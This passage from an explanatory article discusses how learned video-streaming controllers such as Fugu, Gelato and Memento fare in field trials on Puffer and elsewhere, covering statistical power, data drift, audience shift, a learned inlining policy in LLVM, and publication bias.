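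Simulated training alone therefore can't explain Pensieve's poor results. Pensieve's goal, which differs from Gelato's, now looks like a more important cause. But the two systems' networks and inputs also differ, and no trial has changed all three one at a time.

Gelato also benefited from a change in which traces it practised on. Fewer than 6.5% of the Puffer traces were too slow for the highest video quality, so random sampling would have given it little practice on difficult connections. Patel and colleagues grouped similar traces and gave each group a weight of

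$$W = \frac{1}{f}$$

where *f* is the group's share of the traces. Every group then appears equally often in training. Judging by their published percentages, this version stalled about 55% less than an otherwise identical Gelato trained on randomly chosen traces.

Data from a randomised trial can also improve the simulator. Alomar and colleagues used Puffer's logs to separate the hidden capacity of each connection from the effect of the controller's choices. Their simulator's predictions of stall rates were off by at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for one that replayed the recorded speeds. They used their simulator to retune an older rule called BOLA, which then stalled 2.6 times less in live use. The retuned rule seems to have kept its lead over BBA, since the percentages from Gelato's year on Puffer imply that it still stalled about 24% less.

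### How much data a field trial needs

Stalls are rare and a few bad streams contribute many of them, so estimating the average stall rate precisely takes a lot of video. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the 95% margin of error was between 13% and 21% of each stall rate. Yan and colleagues estimate that a trial with one year of video per controller could not detect a 20% difference in stalling.

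Their own margins suggest that this is, if anything, too optimistic. If margins shrink with the square root of the amount of data, and two controllers have equal margins, the margin on the difference between them is roughly

$$\sqrt{2} \times m \times \sqrt{\frac{2.5}{n}}$$

where *m* is the margin at 2.5 years and *n* is the number of years of video per controller. With one year each, this gives 29% to 47%. Yan and colleagues also say that about two years of data can reliably separate controllers that differ by 15%, but the same formula gives a margin of at least 21% for two years each. Detecting a 10% difference would take somewhere between 8 and 22 years per controller.

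A year of video here means a year of total viewing time across all users. With 60 people watching at once, Puffer collects that much in about six days. Yan and colleagues understand that YouTube has over 60 million simultaneous streams, which would provide nearly two years of video every second. A large company can therefore measure effects that a university can't.

Earlier work on video controllers claimed improvements of 3% to 25%, based on recorded traces or live experiments lasting hours or days. With a month of video per controller, the formula gives a margin of about 100% or more, so a short live trial could easily miss a real improvement of the size claimed, or report one that didn't exist. Replaying the same traces to every controller removes most of this noise, but not the error from choosing unrepresentative traces, so a replay can give precise results that don't hold in deployment.

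### Drift over months and years

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu daily because they expected the internet to change. They compared the daily version with copies frozen in February, March, April and May 2019. In tests that lasted until January 2020, they found no benefit from daily retraining, to their "surprise and disappointment". The tests covered 10.7 years of video, or about two years for each of the five versions, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

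*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) covers almost 900 days of the same comparison. Daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced stalling by about 4% on average, but in individual months the retrained version stalled anywhere from half to twice as much as the frozen one. Chance probably accounts for some of this variation, because at Puffer's usual load each of five controllers gets only about a year of video per month.

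They attribute the small benefit to random samples of recent data consisting mostly of ordinary connections. They built a system called Memento that keeps a million training samples and tends to discard those that resemble many others. It retrains Fugu only when the stored samples cover enough new cases. In a live test from October 2022 to July 2023, it retrained Fugu four times in the first eight days and three times in the following nine months. Fugu with Memento was stalled for 14% less of the time than the February 2019 version, with almost the same picture quality.

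Each version had about 10.8 years of video. By the formula above, the margin on the difference would be 9% to 14%, so the improvement is probably real but only just detectable. Dietmüller and colleagues also say that Memento helped 3.5 times as much as daily retraining. That claim is weaker because the two gains were measured over different periods, as Puffer stopped running the daily version 17 days after Memento's test began.

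These results suggest that a frozen controller can last for years on one service, though it may lose some performance. In 2019, the daily version of Fugu stalled 32% less than BBA. In Gelato's year on Puffer, the frozen February 2019 version stalled only about 14% less than BBA. Fugu's advantage may have shrunk as connections changed, but the margins of error in the 2019 trial are wide enough that it may not have shrunk at all.

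The audience can change as well. Between February 2019 and February 2025, the frozen Fugu's stall rate on Puffer fell by roughly half. Since the controller stayed the same, its workload must have become easier. In *Into the Wild*, Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) suspect that viewers with poor connections stopped using the site while those with good ones stayed. Better internet connections could also explain the trend. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison of controllers for the current audience, but that audience may not be representative of others.

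### The same controllers with a different audience

Hoffman and colleagues therefore tested Puffer's best controllers elsewhere, setting up servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai. They paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch for an average of 2 minutes and 45 seconds. Paid viewers have less reason to leave when the video stalls. The controllers were BBA, the February 2019 version of Fugu, and two from Patel and colleagues' work, called Maguro (trained on rebalanced traces) and Unagi (trained on randomly chosen traces).

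On Puffer, Maguro and Unagi both beat Fugu, and BBA came last. In the new trial, Maguro's and Unagi's stall rates were 277% and 265% higher than Fugu's, while BBA stalled about as little as Fugu. In São Paulo, Maguro and Unagi stalled more than 3% of the time. An operator who chose among these controllers using Puffer's results would have chosen badly for these viewers, even though those results came from years of real use.

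Fugu's design may explain why it held up better. It learns only to predict arrival times and leaves the choice of chunk to a planner that works the same way in every environment. A bad prediction can still cause a bad choice, but the planner accounts for the current buffer each time.

Short sessions may also have contributed. Patel and colleagues report training on traces of 3 to 17 minutes, so the average session in the new trial was shorter than the shortest trace. The first few seconds, when the buffer is nearly empty, count for much more in a short session. Running the same controllers on Puffer and scoring only the first three minutes of each session would test this explanation.

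The trial is also small, with 510 hours of video, only 20 of them from the server in Mumbai. Stalls were much more common than on Puffer, which makes large differences easier to detect, so the overall reversal is fairly convincing. The order of the controllers in any one city is much less certain.

### A learned policy inside a compiler

Some deployments are far easier to measure. A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. As it does so, it decides whether to inline a function, which means copying the function's code into the place that calls it. In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried to make programs smaller by replacing the hand-written rules for this decision in LLVM, a widely used compiler, with a small neural network.

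The reward for inlining a function is the reduction in the size of the code that calls it, plus the size of the function itself if the compiler can then delete the original. Suppose a 100-byte caller grows to 130 bytes when the compiler inlines a 50-byte function into it. The program shrinks by 20 bytes if the compiler deletes the original function, but grows by 30 if other code still uses it.

Trofin and colleagues report programs up to 7% smaller than with LLVM's strongest existing setting for size, though typical savings may be lower. They trained the network on one collection of code and found that it also worked well on a variety of other programs, and on the original collection after months of further development. The workload shift here was therefore a change in the code being compiled.

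They can detect much smaller effects than Puffer can, because they can compile the same code with both policies and compare the sizes exactly. They chose size over speed for the first project partly because speed measurements are noisy. The code also doesn't react to the compiler's choices the way a viewer or a network connection reacts to a video controller's.

Trofin and colleagues ruled out learning during use because engineers need the same source code to produce the same program every time. They also regard frequent retraining as an obstacle to adoption, so they needed a policy that lasts for months. The network decides only whether to inline, and trusted code does the copying, so a bad decision can make a program larger or slower but shouldn't make it incorrect. If the policy performs poorly on one part of a program, engineers can return to the hand-written rules for that part.

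### Trials that nobody publishes

A company that tries a learned controller and abandons it has little reason to write a paper about it. Published deployments therefore probably work better than deployments in general, and nobody outside these companies knows by how much.

Noise makes this selection worse. Suppose a new controller reduces stalling by 10%, and several companies test it in trials that can detect only differences of 30% or more. Most will find nothing conclusive. Any company that does find a significant improvement will have measured at least 30%, three times the true effect. If only that company publishes, readers will overestimate the effect, even if the trial was careful and the report honest.

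Puffer is less vulnerable to this because it committed to posting its data every week, whichever controller was ahead. Outsiders could therefore follow the frozen Fugu for six years.
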